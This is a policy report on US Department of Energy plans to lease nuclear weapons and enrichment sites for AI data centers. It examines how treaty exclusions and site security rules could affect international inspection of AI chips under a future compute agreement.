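# AI Data Centers on Restricted US Nuclear Sites and the Prospects for International Inspection

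## Background: nuclear safeguards, federal data center sites and AI agreements

The US Department of Energy owns the land where the United States built its nuclear arsenal, and is now offering parts of it to companies that want to build large data centers for artificial intelligence (AI). Meanwhile, researchers and some officials have been discussing international agreements to limit or monitor advanced AI. Most of these proposals depend on states reporting their computing hardware and letting outsiders check the reports. Governments are less willing to admit outsiders to nuclear weapons sites than to almost anywhere else, so the data center plans may conflict with such agreements. The practical questions are whether a state could still declare AI hardware on such land and whether foreign inspectors could still get access to it.

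Reactors at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina made plutonium and tritium for American warheads during the Cold War, and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the branch of the Energy Department that maintains the warheads, still works there. In July 2026 the NNSA chose Amentum, an engineering company, to negotiate a phased lease for an AI data center with its own power supply, according to World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026). Marcellus Drilling News' *Potential 2 GW Gas-Fired Project Planned for SC Savannah River Site* (2026) describes a plan for a 1-gigawatt data center and about 2 gigawatts of on-site generation, from natural gas at first and from advanced reactors later. The Energy Department also wants to turn a Cold War uranium enrichment plant in Kentucky into an AI data center, according to ABC News' *Federal government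 to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026).

### Why an agreement would start from chips

AI compute means the specialized chips that train and run AI models, and the data centers that house those chips. To train a large model, a developer runs a learning algorithm over an enormous amount of data, using many thousands of chips at once for weeks or months. Copies of the trained model then run on similar chips to answer users or carry out tasks.

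AI computing power is usually measured in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips, released in 2022, that would provide the same computing power. One H100 draws up to 700 watts, or roughly 1,400 watts including its share of the servers, networking and cooling. A gigawatt could therefore run about 700,000 H100s. Newer chips do more work per watt, so a new one-gigawatt data center would have a higher capacity in H100-equivalents.

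Designers of AI agreements focus on chips because the other ingredients of AI are hard to track. A trained model is a file that anyone who has it can copy in minutes and carry out of a building on a drive, and much the same is true of training data and algorithms. Chips are physical objects with serial numbers. Very few companies can make the advanced ones, and large clusters need power supplies and cooling systems that are difficult to hide. An agreement could cap the number of chips in a country, require owners to register clusters above a certain size, or forbid training runs beyond a certain scale, and each of these rules requires someone to know where the chips are. Nuclear diplomacy took a similar approach. Knowledge of how a bomb works spread long ago, but plutonium and highly enriched uranium remained scarce, so the international system tracks the material.

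The comparison between chips and nuclear material has limits. Weapons-grade plutonium has few peaceful uses, whereas the same rack of chips can serve a hospital and train a military model on the same day. An inspector who counts chips can put an upper limit on what a state could do with them but cannot tell what the state is actually doing. Algorithms also improve every year, so a fixed cap on chips would allow more capable AI over time.

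### Declarations and inspections

If two states agree to a cap, each begins by making a declaration, a formal report that lists the address and operator of every large data center and the number and type of chips it holds. A declaration is worth little unless somebody can check it. In an on-site inspection, foreign or international inspectors visit a data center to do so. They might count racks in a few halls and compare a sample of serial numbers with the declaration.

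The host has secrets unrelated to the cap, such as the design of a company's network or the purpose of the building next door. The standard compromise is managed access, in which the host and inspectors agree on limits beforehand. The host may cover equipment, fix the route and the hours, or open a random selection of rooms rather than all of them. In return, it must leave enough in view for the inspectors to reach a judgment. Most disputes start over how much the inspectors need to see.

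Routine visits cover only the sites a state has declared, so the state could keep undeclared chips elsewhere. If another party's satellites detect an undeclared building with a new substation and rows of cooling units, that party may want a challenge inspection, which is requested on suspicion and can take place at a site the host never declared. Challenge inspections are the hardest kind to accept because the host cannot prepare every sensitive building in the country for visitors. They are harder still at a weapons site, where the host may have an honest reason to refuse entry and outsiders cannot tell whether it is hiding chips.

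### The IAEA and the American voluntary offer

The longest experience with this sort of checking belongs to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a body in Vienna linked to the United Nations. Its safeguards are a system of accounting, cameras, seals and visits that checks whether states divert nuclear material from peaceful use. The core of the system is bookkeeping. The operator of a plant takes the stock at the start of a period, adds what arrived and subtracts what left:

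expected stock = opening stock + receipts − shipments

Inspectors then verify the physical stock. Any difference between the recorded and verified amounts is called "material unaccounted for". It is seldom zero, because powders and solutions can't be measured exactly, so inspectors have to judge whether measurement error explains it. Chips would be easier to account for because they come in whole units. But the opening stock would be hard to establish, because several million advanced chips were in use worldwide before any agreement required anyone to record them.

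Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which took effect in 1970, states without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. The five states that the treaty recognizes as nuclear powers, including the United States, have no such obligation. During the negotiations, industrial countries such as West Germany and Japan objected that inspections would burden their nuclear companies and expose commercial secrets, while American competitors would be exempt. President Lyndon Johnson responded in 1967 by offering to open American facilities to inspection too. The United States signed the resulting agreement, known as the voluntary offer, in 1977, and it has been in force since 1980. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) says in *U.S. – IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2020) that the agreement is meant to show other countries that safeguards will not put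 their nuclear facilities at an economic disadvantage.

The US government keeps a list of eligible facilities, and the IAEA selects from it. Under the national security exclusion, the list leaves out facilities associated with activities of direct national security significance. More than 250 facilities licensed by the NRC, the regulator of civilian nuclear plants, have appeared on the list over the years. By the time of the NRC's account, the IAEA had inspected only twelve of them, and four were submitting accounting data. The list can also include Energy Department locations if the government has reviewed them and found that they are not associated with such activities, so department ownership alone does not exclude a facility.

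The voluntary offer covers only nuclear material, so the IAEA has no right to count chips at Savannah River or anywhere else. If the developer eventually builds reactors there, their fuel might become eligible for safeguards, but the chips would not. The exclusion matters for AI only as a model. American officials drafting an AI agreement would have to protect weapons work, and they could reuse a clause that the United States has operated under since 1980.

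The same exclusion would have a different effect in an AI agreement. The Non-Proliferation Treaty permits the United States to have nuclear weapons, so nothing done inside an excluded facility breaks a limit that the IAEA enforces. The US safeguards offer is a gesture of fairness, and it can serve that purpose even with exceptions. But if an AI agreement capped American compute, an excluded building might hold chips that the cap was meant to cover.

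### US-China AI diplomacy in late 2026

As of early December 2026, no AI agreement includes inspections. The United States and China, whose consent such an agreement would need most, have only promised to hold talks and set up a channel for reporting problems to each other.

The US proposed the channel on September 20, 2026, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested to Chinese officials in New York that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Bessent spoke of moving "from opaque to more transparency" but presented the idea as a means of communication and nothing like a treaty, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said export controls on AI chips were not part of the discussion.

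*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington later that week ended without a formal AI agreement. According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), the two governments announced a regular dialogue that was to meet by November. The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue," after President Trump's preferred term for AI. The two governments also accepted the incident channel. The American and Chinese texts, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), closely match. Both say the dialogue is for exchanging views on risks and benefits, and neither includes a duty to disclose hardware.

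Bessent gave a few more details on November 10. The two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in control, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), which also notes that Trump was reluctant in September to add new guardrails for fear of losing the American lead. Exchanging test methods is useful and may build the habit of contact that any later agreement would need, but each side decides what to share. Either government can also choose not to report an incident through the incident channel, and the other has no right to inspect.

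Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC the next day that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he described the understanding at one point as covering "any military decisions" and at another as covering only the launch of a major military operation. Xi's statement was broader and did not mention the military. He said the two countries should prevent AI risks and make sure that AI always stays under human control, according to Xinhua's *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026), a Russian-language report by the Chinese state news agency. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work, as Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi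 agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. It would be hard to verify in any case, because an inspector can examine a hall full of chips far more easily than whether an officer really weighed a decision or just pressed a button.

The two countries do discuss chips constantly, as goods that one side withholds from the other. Bessent said in the same interview that Nvidia's second-tier H200 was still the best chip China could buy under license, that few Chinese orders had come in, and that China was trying to build its own chip industry. The Commerce Department had tightened the rules again that week, including for data centers abroad where Chinese customers rent computing power. This affects inspection indirectly, because as long as China relies on American chips, American sales records give Washington a rough idea of how many chips China has. The more chips China makes at home, the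 less those records cover, and the more an agreement would have to rely on Chinese declarations and on visits to check them.

The wider prospects for arms control are poor. Trump, Xi and President Vladimir Putin of Russia issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen that promised dialogue on nuclear risks but included no timetable or plan for arms control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). New START, the last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, expired in February 2026. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) notes that China has little reason to accept limits on its arsenal of about 600 warheads when the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each. A country that believes it is behind in AI compute might likewise see little reason to accept a cap on chips.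 Trump and Xi can next discuss these issues at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they also have unresolved tariff issues to address.

### Three candidate answers

There are no AI inspections to study, so the evidence on restricted siting has to come from treaty texts, site documents, draft agreements, the record of nuclear and chemical inspectors, and experiments with new equipment. This evidence can be used to test three possible answers to the question of how restricted siting affects the prospects for inspection.

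Restricted siting could block inspection. The United States might carry the national security exclusion over into an AI agreement and apply it to any data center on weapons land. Even without such a clause, inspectors might have to pass through security areas, which are zones inside Energy Department sites with their own access rules, and the authorities could refuse them entry. Colocation, which means placing AI compute on the same site as military or nuclear weapons work, would then prevent inspection even if nobody had planned it that way. A government could also choose such sites deliberately to keep chips out of an agreement.

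Another answer is that access can be arranged. A private company leasing land at the edge of a large federal site may have its own gate and road, and no weapons work in its buildings. Where the surroundings are more sensitive, managed access could let inspectors see the chips and nothing else. Inspectors would still have to learn enough, under the agreed limits, to tell an honest declaration from a false one.

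The remaining answer is that siting matters little, which people believe for opposite reasons. Pessimists expect states to refuse foreign inspectors at any leading data center, whether on a weapons site or in a suburb, because the models inside are among their most important secrets. Optimists think inspectors may hardly need to enter, because states can find large data centers and estimate their size from outside using national technical means (their own satellites, sensors and other intelligence).

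Different access rules could apply within the same site. At Savannah River, a leased commercial building near the perimeter might be open to inspectors on ordinary terms, while a classified cluster a few miles further in remained closed to anyone without a clearance.

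## What treaty and statute texts exclude from inspection

American negotiators have already written clauses that can keep nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors out of certain sites. The clauses differ on whether a state must report a site and who decides when inspectors must stay outside. Both differences matter for a data center on a nuclear weapons site.

### How the voluntary offer works

The national security exclusion in Article 1 of the voluntary offer applies to any facility "associated with" activities of direct national security significance, not only to weapons plants. A civilian building could be associated with military work through its owner, a customer or a neighbor. The United States has sole authority to decide which facilities are eligible, according to the State Department Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation's *Agreement Between The United States of America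 and The International Atomic Energy Agency*.

A facility has to pass several American reviews before it joins the list given to the IAEA. The NRC and the Energy Department propose additions, and the IAEA cannot add facilities itself. Military offices then have 60 days to check each proposed facility for defense interests nearby, under the Department of Defense's *Application of the National Security Exclusion to the Agreements* (2019). If they lack the information to judge a facility, they exclude it until the information arrives. The president must also give two congressional committees at least 60 days' notice of an addition and explain why the facility has no direct national security significance. Congress can block the addition by joint resolution, a condition that dates from the Senate's approval of the agreement in 1980, according to the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *The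 Protocol to the Agreement of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2004).

Under Article 34, the United States may remove a facility from the list at any time without giving a reason. If the IAEA has already selected the facility, the government must normally give advance notice stating the removal date and the amount and composition of the nuclear material inside, but it can skip this notice in exceptional circumstances. Article 12 also lets the United States move nuclear material from a safeguarded facility to an unlisted one without giving a reason, as long as it notifies the IAEA first. Safeguards end when the material leaves.

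Because of these rights, inspectors have a narrower task in the United States than in countries without nuclear weapons. They check only that the US government does not remove material from a safeguarded facility without following the notice rules. The agreement does not cover what happens to the material afterwards.

Cost has limited the IAEA's selections from the beginning. During the negotiations, officials calculated that the American and British offers together covered as many facilities as all the states without nuclear weapons had, so inspecting every one would have doubled the safeguards budget. Australia proposed that the IAEA concentrate on plants of advanced design and plants that mattered for international competition, and the IAEA adopted those criteria. It can select other plants under a separate Reporting Protocol, which the Federation of American Scientists' *Protocol to the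 Agreement Between the United States of America* reproduces. The IAEA receives accounts and design information for those plants but does not routinely inspect them.

The list held more than 200 facilities in 1980 and close to 300 by December 2020, according to the NRC's *IAEA Safeguards*. In that time the IAEA selected about 20 for inspection, so an operator on the list could reasonably expect never to be inspected. By the NRC's fullest count, 13 of the selected facilities held NRC licenses: six power reactors, five fuel factories and two projects that diluted highly enriched uranium. The NRC's other pages give 12. At the end of 2020 the IAEA was inspecting only one American facility, the Energy Department's K-Area vault at Savannah River. Hanks's *IAEA Safeguards at United States Commercial Nuclear Facilities and Locations* identifies the four facilities that only report as three fuel factories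 and the Urenco enrichment plant in New Mexico.

Britain's offer has the same structure. According to *Voluntary Offer Agreement*, by the British nuclear regulator ONR, the government offers its civil nuclear facilities for inspection but may remove a facility or withdraw material for national security reasons. The British terms are better for inspectors in one respect, because ONR sends the IAEA accounting reports and basic design information for every facility on offer, whereas American operators send them only after the IAEA selects their facility. The IAEA still gets no figures for British facilities that the government has held back.

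### What the Additional Protocol excludes

After the 1991 Gulf War, the world learned that Iraq had run parts of a secret weapons program close to facilities that the IAEA was already visiting. In 1997 the IAEA approved a model Additional Protocol, which requires states to report more of their nuclear activity and lets inspectors into more places, including some that a state has not declared. The United States accepted the whole model text but added Article 1.b, which lets it exclude inspectors, and Article 1.c, which lets it admit them under managed access to protect national security.

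Under the voluntary offer, the government can only include or exclude whole facilities. Article 1.b of the Protocol lets it exclude activities of direct national security significance and any "locations or information associated with such activities." It can therefore declare a laboratory but withhold one room or one document. The exclusion for information applies at any location, so if officials decide that a figure is sensitive, they can withhold it from every declaration, including one about an ordinary commercial building.

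Linton Brooks, who then ran the NNSA, told senators in 2004 that the United States could invoke the exclusion "unilaterally and without explanation" and that the IAEA had no right to question it. In 2002 Kenneth Brill, the American ambassador in Vienna, wrote to the head of the IAEA that the United States would make "full and repeated use" of both rights. Brill also ruled out environmental sampling (collecting dust or soil to look for traces of nuclear work) at any current or former weapons production site. The Senate Committee on Foreign Relations made the letter part of the terms on which it recommended approval.

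Brill also wrote that the United States would report only those unclassified activities to which it could give inspectors enough access to check the report. This rule may matter more for AI. It is sensible because a declaration that nobody can verify invites suspicion. In an AI agreement, however, any data center closed to inspectors would also be left out of the declaration, so the other side could neither visit it nor get a reported chip count.

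Managed access is milder than full exclusion. Every state with an Additional Protocol can use it to protect commercial secrets, safety and information that would help someone build a bomb. Article 1.c lets the United States also use it to protect national security, and the United States and the IAEA agreed on a list of measures in advance. The host may remove papers from offices, log off computers, cover sensitive equipment and, in exceptional cases, let only individual inspectors into certain areas. The committee expected officials to choose managed access where unclassified civil work shared an installation with national security work and inspectors could see the civil part without learning secrets. A commercial data center on land leased at a weapons site would fit that description well. If officials doubted that covers and escorts would be enough, they could still use the full exclusion.

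### The implementing statute and the Pentagon's rules

Congress passed an implementing act in December 2006, and the Protocol took effect in 2009. The treaty allows the government to exclude sites, but the act requires it to exclude some of them. The U.S. Code's *Protection of National Security Information and Activities* prohibits declaring or inspecting any "current or former" Defense or Energy Department site of direct national security significance under the Protocol. Congress would have to change the law before an official could show such a site to the IAEA under the Protocol.

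The ban depends on what counts as a site of direct national security significance. If the term covered everything inside the fence of a weapons complex, a leased data center there would be off limits to inspectors whatever it did. The government has not read the similar phrase in the voluntary offer that broadly, since it listed the K-Area vault even though the vault is at Savannah River, which also hosts weapons work. The word "former" supports a broader reading, because a parcel could keep its significance after the department stopped using it. For example, old buildings or soil might reveal how the United States made warhead materials.

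The act also requires American officials to accompany inspectors at all times and the president to order a security assessment of the inspected sites at least every five years. Under the U.S. Code's *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* chapter, inspectors may not look at pricing, personnel or research data unless the Protocol requires it. Nuclear inspectors don't need most of this data because their job is to measure material. But logs of what an AI company trained, and for how long, are also research data, and an agreement that limited training runs would be hard to check without them.

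The Energy Department has its own manual for carrying out the agreements, but the Pentagon's instruction shows most clearly how far an agency can stretch the exclusion. The instruction excludes any place of direct national security significance that the Department of Defense owns, leases, funds or uses, or once did, and it defines significance to include research, training, supply and infrastructure. It also excludes other facilities whose "proximity to or association with" such a place could give inspectors access to it. On that reading, a commercial data center could be excluded because the military rents a few racks in it, or because the road to it passes a military building.

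When a defense contractor has activities to report under the Protocol, the Pentagon's purchasing rules (the DFARS) require the program manager either to assess whether and how the IAEA could have access or to write a justification for excluding it. The justification goes to other officials, and the IAEA never receives it.

### A duty to declare: the Chemical Weapons Convention

The United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention on April 25, 1997, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations* (1999). The convention requires each member to declare any chemical weapons it holds, the plants that made them, and industrial plants that handle certain chemicals above set amounts. Members do not choose which of these places to declare, and the requirement applies equally to plants on military bases.

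Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member can request a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory, and the host cannot veto it. The Convention's Executive Council can stop the inspection, but only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. Once inspectors arrive, the host can limit what they see under the rules for managed access, but it must then make every reasonable effort to resolve the suspicion by other means.

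American law has a national security exception that the Convention lacks. Section 6727 of Title 22 of the U.S. Code allows the president to deny a request to inspect any facility in the country after determining that the inspection "may pose a threat to the national security interests of the United States." The president needs to find only a possible threat, and "any facility" includes an ordinary chemical factory. The section calls for consistency with the aim of eliminating chemical weapons but sets no test for it. The U.S. Code's *Authority to conduct inspections* also requires inspections to have authorization from an American office called the National Authority. No court can review a presidential objection to an individual inspector.

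A president who used Section 6727 to refuse a valid challenge inspection would be acting legally under US law but breaching the Convention, because a country cannot use its own statutes to excuse breaking a treaty. The requesting state would at least know that the United States had refused. Under the voluntary offer, the United States can leave a facility off the list without breaking any rule, and other states cannot tell from the omission whether the facility holds secrets or just has no nuclear material.

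### One data center under two draft agreements

Suppose a company leases land inside an Energy Department nuclear site and fills five halls with 100,000 H100-equivalents each. Four halls serve commercial customers, and the fifth runs weapons calculations for the NNSA. An AI agreement caps each country at 20 million H100-equivalents, and American data centers elsewhere hold 19.55 million. The new data center brings the true US total to 20.05 million, which is 50,000 over the cap.

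A draft modeled on the voluntary offer would have the government list data centers with no direct national security significance, and inspectors would choose from that list. If the draft instead followed the Chemical Weapons Convention, each state would declare every data center above a certain size, and inspectors could visit any of them under managed access.

| What the host could withhold | Eligible-list draft | Universal-duty draft |
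|---|---|---|
| The data center's existence and address | Yes, by leaving it off the list | No |
| The number of chips | Yes | No |
| Entry to the commercial halls | Yes | No, but it could restrict routes and cover equipment |
| Entry to the NNSA hall | Yes | Partly, if it offered another way to confirm the count |
| What the chips compute | Yes | Yes, if the cap concerns only numbers |
| Its reasons for keeping inspectors out | Yes | No, it would have to address the suspicion |

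Under the eligible-list draft, the government could leave out the whole data center and declare 19.55 million chips. Inspectors could check every listed chip, find no errors and still miss the breach of the cap. Their count would give only a minimum for American compute, so it could not show that the total was under the cap. The other side would have to estimate the rest from satellite images and other intelligence, and it could not demand an explanation for a large unlisted building.

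The universal-duty draft would require the government to report all 500,000 units, so it would have to admit the breach or lie about it. Inspectors might detect a lie, depending on how much they could see under managed access. If the host covered all the computers, inspectors could not count them. For the NNSA hall, the host might offer delivery records or power readings instead. The agreement would have to settle beforehand whether such substitutes were good enough, because both sides could argue during the inspection over the meaning of a phrase like "every reasonable effort".

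A single added clause can also deprive a universal duty of most of its effect. If the Senate insisted on the wording of Article 1.b, officials could classify the number of chips in the NNSA hall as information of direct national security significance. The declaration would then list 400,000 units on the site and 19.95 million in the country, just under the cap. If officials excluded the whole site, the declared national total would again be 19.55 million. The United States accepted the full text of the model Additional Protocol and still kept this power, so a future agreement could look universal but work like the voluntary offer.

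Any such clause would also protect the other side. States without nuclear weapons accepted Protocols with no equivalent of Article 1.b, but China would be unlikely to sign an AI agreement on such unequal terms. If the United States could exclude data centers on nuclear weapons sites, China could exclude data centers on army bases. American negotiators would have to decide whether keeping inspectors out of the US sites was worth losing access to the Chinese ones.

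### A reactor next door

A power reactor built beside a data center could qualify for the existing list, because DOE's *List of Facilities Eligible for Safeguards* defines its entries as facilities that contain nuclear material. The opening pages of the NRC's *U.S. Facilities Eligible for IAEA Safeguards* (2018) list commercial reactors, and Energy Department facilities have been on the list since 1980. A new type of reactor would also meet the IAEA's old criterion of advanced design, so inspectors might prefer it to another conventional plant.

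Powering an AI data center could count against the reactor's eligibility for safeguards. President Trump's Executive Order 14299, which the Federal Register published as *Deploying Advanced Nuclear Reactor Technologies for National Security* (2025), told the energy secretary to begin designating AI data centers at Energy Department sites as critical defense facilities "where appropriate." The order treats the power plants those data centers need, including nuclear ones, as defense critical electric infrastructure. These labels come from a law on protecting the power grid and do not settle eligibility for safeguards. The order also requires officials to respect nonproliferation obligations and meet the highest safeguards standards. Still, an official who wanted to keep the reactor off the list of eligible facilities could argue that a plant built to power a critical defense facility is associated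 with national security activities almost by definition.

If the government did list the reactor and the IAEA selected it, the Additional Protocol might require the United States to describe the data center. Article 2 requires a general description of each building on a nuclear site, including its use. A 2011 Federal Register notice, reproduced by the export compliance service Visual Compliance, confirms that this duty applies to the sites of facilities the IAEA has selected. But the United States draws the site boundary when it submits the reactor's design information, so it could leave the data center outside. The Protocol also counts some neighboring installations that provide or use essential services as part of a site, but its examples are nuclear installations, such as waste plants, and would be difficult to extend to a data center.

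The IAEA may also ask about a building outside the boundary if it thinks the building is functionally related to a nuclear site. A data center that buys all of a reactor's electricity might qualify. The United States must then make every reasonable effort to describe the activities there and identify who runs them. It could answer with only the company's name and the words "commercial data processing," or refuse to give even that under Article 1.b.

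Inspectors who got into the building this way might still see no chips, because the agreed list of managed access measures specifically allows the host to cover computers. Even if they did see the racks, Article 5 of the voluntary offer forbids the IAEA from sharing what it learns with any state or other organization, with a narrow exception for its own board and staff. A body set up to verify an AI agreement would therefore need its own access rights.

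### What the wording leaves open

The United States has often excluded less from inspection than the texts allow. It could have satisfied the voluntary offer with a far shorter list of facilities. In July 1983 it added a gas centrifuge plant at Portsmouth, Ohio, to the list. The IAEA selected the plant the next month, and inspectors made unannounced visits to the centrifuge halls. The government removed the plant from the list only in 1985, after canceling the project and taking out the nuclear material. Brooks assured senators that the Protocol's clause was not "a national inconvenience exemption."

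The United States gave up little by showing that restraint while no limit on its own activities was at stake. A government close to a cap on AI chips would have a stronger motive to exclude as much as the same wording allows. If an AI agreement copied the voluntary offer, a president could lawfully keep inspectors out of a data center at Savannah River. It is unclear from the texts whether a president would do so, especially if China could respond by closing one of its own data centers to inspectors.

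## What site records show about access to the planned data centers

The Energy Department's solicitations, lease terms and announcements show roughly where the planned data centers will be and who will be able to reach them. Companies will build and run them, mostly for commercial customers. Two of the five sites are closed uranium plants. A clause that protects weapons work would have little effect on a data center miles from that work. Savannah River is the hardest case because everyone who enters the site must follow its badge and access rules, even to reach leased land.

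### How the siting program works

In April 2025 the department named 16 of its sites as possible hosts for AI data centers and asked industry for advice. It received more than 300 responses, according to *DOE selects four complex sites for AI data center deployment* (Rorie, 2025). In July it chose four sites to offer first: Savannah River, the Paducah plant in Kentucky, the Oak Ridge Reservation in Tennessee and Idaho National Laboratory. A fifth project, at the closed Portsmouth enrichment plant in Ohio, followed in March 2026.

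The data center deals are closer to ordinary real estate deals, though officials describe the program in military language. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said in the Department of Energy announcement of the four sites that the program would "accelerate the next Manhattan Project". *Department of Energy Solicits Proposals for AI Data Centers and Co-located Power*, the law firm Perkins Coie's comparison of the four solicitations, explains that a company leases the land "as is, where is" and pays to build, run and eventually remove the data center. The department does not commit to buying any computing from it.

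Idaho's tenants would get 6 to 18 months for planning, a year or two for construction and at least ten years of operation (McDonald, Greenberg and colleagues, 2025, *DOE Opportunity to Lease INL Land for AI Data Centers*). Oak Ridge offers leases of 20 to 30 years with options to renew, and Savannah River offers up to 50 years. A company that signs at Savannah River in 2027 could still be there in the 2070s, so an AI agreement might well come in the middle of a lease. Reserving the right to bring in inspectors would be easier for the government now, while it is still negotiating the leases, than adding that right later.

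The Department of Energy restricts who can own and use the data centers. At Savannah River and Oak Ridge, bidders must be organized in the United States and be majority American-owned. Officials review Savannah River bidders for foreign influence. The Oak Ridge *Request for Proposals* bars "Entities of Concern", a federal label for organizations that officials consider security risks, and requires bidders to disclose their foreign connections. The winning company may choose its own subtenants, except foreign ones, and may merge with another company if the department agrees.

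These rules apply to owners and tenants, so they would not keep inspectors out. But they make inspection more important to other governments, whose companies will do little business in these data centers and so will have little chance to learn what is in them.

### The ladder of security areas

The department divides its land and buildings into security areas according to what they contain, and the rules for entry get stricter at each step:

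- **General access areas** are open to the public. A visitor center or a public road is a typical example.
- **Property protection areas** have entry controls to prevent theft and damage. People may need a badge there but not a security clearance.
- **Limited areas** hold classified documents or computers, or small amounts of nuclear material. Anyone who enters needs a clearance that matches what they could see, or an escort.
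- **Protected areas** hold larger amounts of weapons-usable material. They add intrusion sensors, armed guards and searches of people and vehicles.
- **Material access areas** lie inside protected areas and hold enough plutonium or highly enriched uranium for a bomb.

The department has two main clearances, L and Q, and Q gives access to more sensitive secrets. Foreign visitors need advance approval even for many areas where nothing is classified.

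One site can contain every kind of area. Savannah River covers 310 square miles, and World Nuclear News lists a University of Georgia ecology laboratory and a branch of the US Forest Service among its occupants. Workers at the same site handle tritium for warheads. An inspector can therefore infer little about how secret a building is from the site it is on. The inspector would also need to know which kind of area the building is in and which areas lie along the road to it.

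The planned data centers fall into three types based on these two facts. An *open hall* stands on leased land outside the security fences, and a visitor can drive up to it and deal only with the tenant's guards. A *gated hall* is also commercial, but visitors must cross a site that the department controls to reach it. A *classified hall* is in a limited area or a stricter one, and its computing is secret.

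Inspecting an open hall would raise the same problems as inspecting a data center in a suburb. For a gated hall, the two sides would also have to agree on badges, escorts and a route. This would be tedious, but the chips would be no more sensitive than those in an open hall. At a classified hall, the host would have secrets to protect in the same room as the chips.

### Savannah River

The NNSA is responsible for the warhead mission at Savannah River and would also be the data center's landlord. It offered companies ten tracts totaling 3,103 acres and expected to lease about 450 acres, roughly 0.2 percent of the site (NNSA 2025).

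Amentum's selection in July 2026 only opened negotiations. The project still needs permits, federal approvals, and safety and security evaluations, as NNSA (2026) noted when it announced the choice. Amentum's partners include DC BLOX, which builds data centers and fiber networks. In early December, *Savannah River draws water-thirsty AI data centers on GA-SC border* (Van Brimmer, 2026) still described the site as a future home for data centers.

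The best evidence on access comes from NNSA's *Request for Proposals* and the agency's answers to bidders, which the procurement service Sweetspot has summarized. NNSA expects tenants to run mainly commercial AI workloads. Workers at a tenant's facility will not need security clearances, so the data center is very unlikely to be inside a limited area. They will still have to follow the site's badging and access rules to get there. The Savannah River project therefore appears to be a gated hall.

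Badging was strict for a tour that the NNSA arranged in March 2026 for companies competing for the contract to run the whole site. Every visitor had to be a US citizen, show government identification and supply part of their Social Security number in advance. The tour was to include working nuclear facilities, so the NNSA may set looser rules for a leased tract on the edge of the site. If it applied the citizenship rule there too, foreign inspectors could not enter without an exception.

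The NNSA's announcement does not identify Amentum's tract. Bidders received map coordinates for all ten tracts, but the agency also said it was willing to negotiate other locations. The distance from the data center to the nearest limited or protected area is therefore unknown. Inspectors could probably reach a tract beside the outer boundary without passing anything sensitive, but if the tract is near the tritium plant, officials would have a reason to object to cameras, instruments and perhaps the inspectors themselves.

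Some of this could still change. The NNSA gave bidders guidelines for altering roads within the site, so Amentum might be able to build a separate entrance. If the data center had its own gate and a fence separating it from the rest of the site, it would become an open hall on a nuclear site. It might still share the site's water system, which the NNSA has offered to tenants. Inspectors who wanted to use cooling water to estimate how hard the chips were working might then need data from the federal part of the site.

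Most of the new computing in the region will be on private land. Van Brimmer counted 12 data center projects in the Savannah River basin, including campuses for OpenAI near Savannah, Google outside Augusta and Meta in Aiken County, which contains much of the nuclear site. Together they would need about 6,325 megawatts, and the NNSA's 1-gigawatt project accounts for about a sixth of that. An exclusion limited to federal land would therefore leave inspectors free to visit the rest.

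### Paducah and Portsmouth

The Paducah plant enriched uranium from the early 1950s until 2013. The investment firm Brookfield now plans to develop and run a data center campus on part of the site, and the energy company NextEra would build and own the campus's power supply. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) puts the private investment at more than $100 billion. NextEra plans 2 gigawatts of gas-fired generation and up to 2.6 gigawatts of battery storage, at or near the campus and connected to the regional grid. Kentucky's utility regulator still has to approve the power service agreement.

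The department gives the campus's size as 1.8 gigawatts and expects construction to finish in 2031. *$100B data center campus coming to DOE land in Kentucky* (Tamborrino, 2026) gives a completion date of 2032 and distinguishes 1.8 gigawatts of utility capacity from about 1.2 gigawatts of computing capacity. At 700,000 H100s per gigawatt, an estimate based on utility capacity implies about 1.26 million chips, while one based on computing capacity implies about 840,000. A foreign government that had only the press releases could therefore be wrong by about 400,000 chips even if no one tried to deceive it.

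Paducah is the clearest evidence that the surroundings of a data center on a nuclear site are not necessarily classified. Its enrichment plant no longer runs, and the method it used is obsolete. ABC News reports that the Department of Energy expects the cleanup to last until 2065 and cost about $17 billion. Workers have to demolish buildings, take apart the uranium converters and treat a large plume of contaminated groundwater. Most of the barriers a visitor would meet on such a site are there for safety.

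The legal basis for the lease supports the same conclusion. Perkins Coie notes that leasing at Paducah falls partly under a 1993 law, the Hall Amendment, which lets the department lease property it does not need at facilities it is closing or reconfiguring. The department identified about 785 of the site's roughly 3,555 acres as available. An official who had leased land as surplus would find it awkward to argue later that the same land had direct national security significance.

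Closed plants still contain some equipment whose design is classified, such as the porous barriers in Paducah's converters that separated lighter uranium atoms from heavier ones. The statute that implements the Additional Protocol covers "former" sites as well as current ones, so an official who wanted to keep inspectors out could cite old equipment awaiting demolition. That argument would be much stronger for a building full of converters than for a new data center half a mile away.

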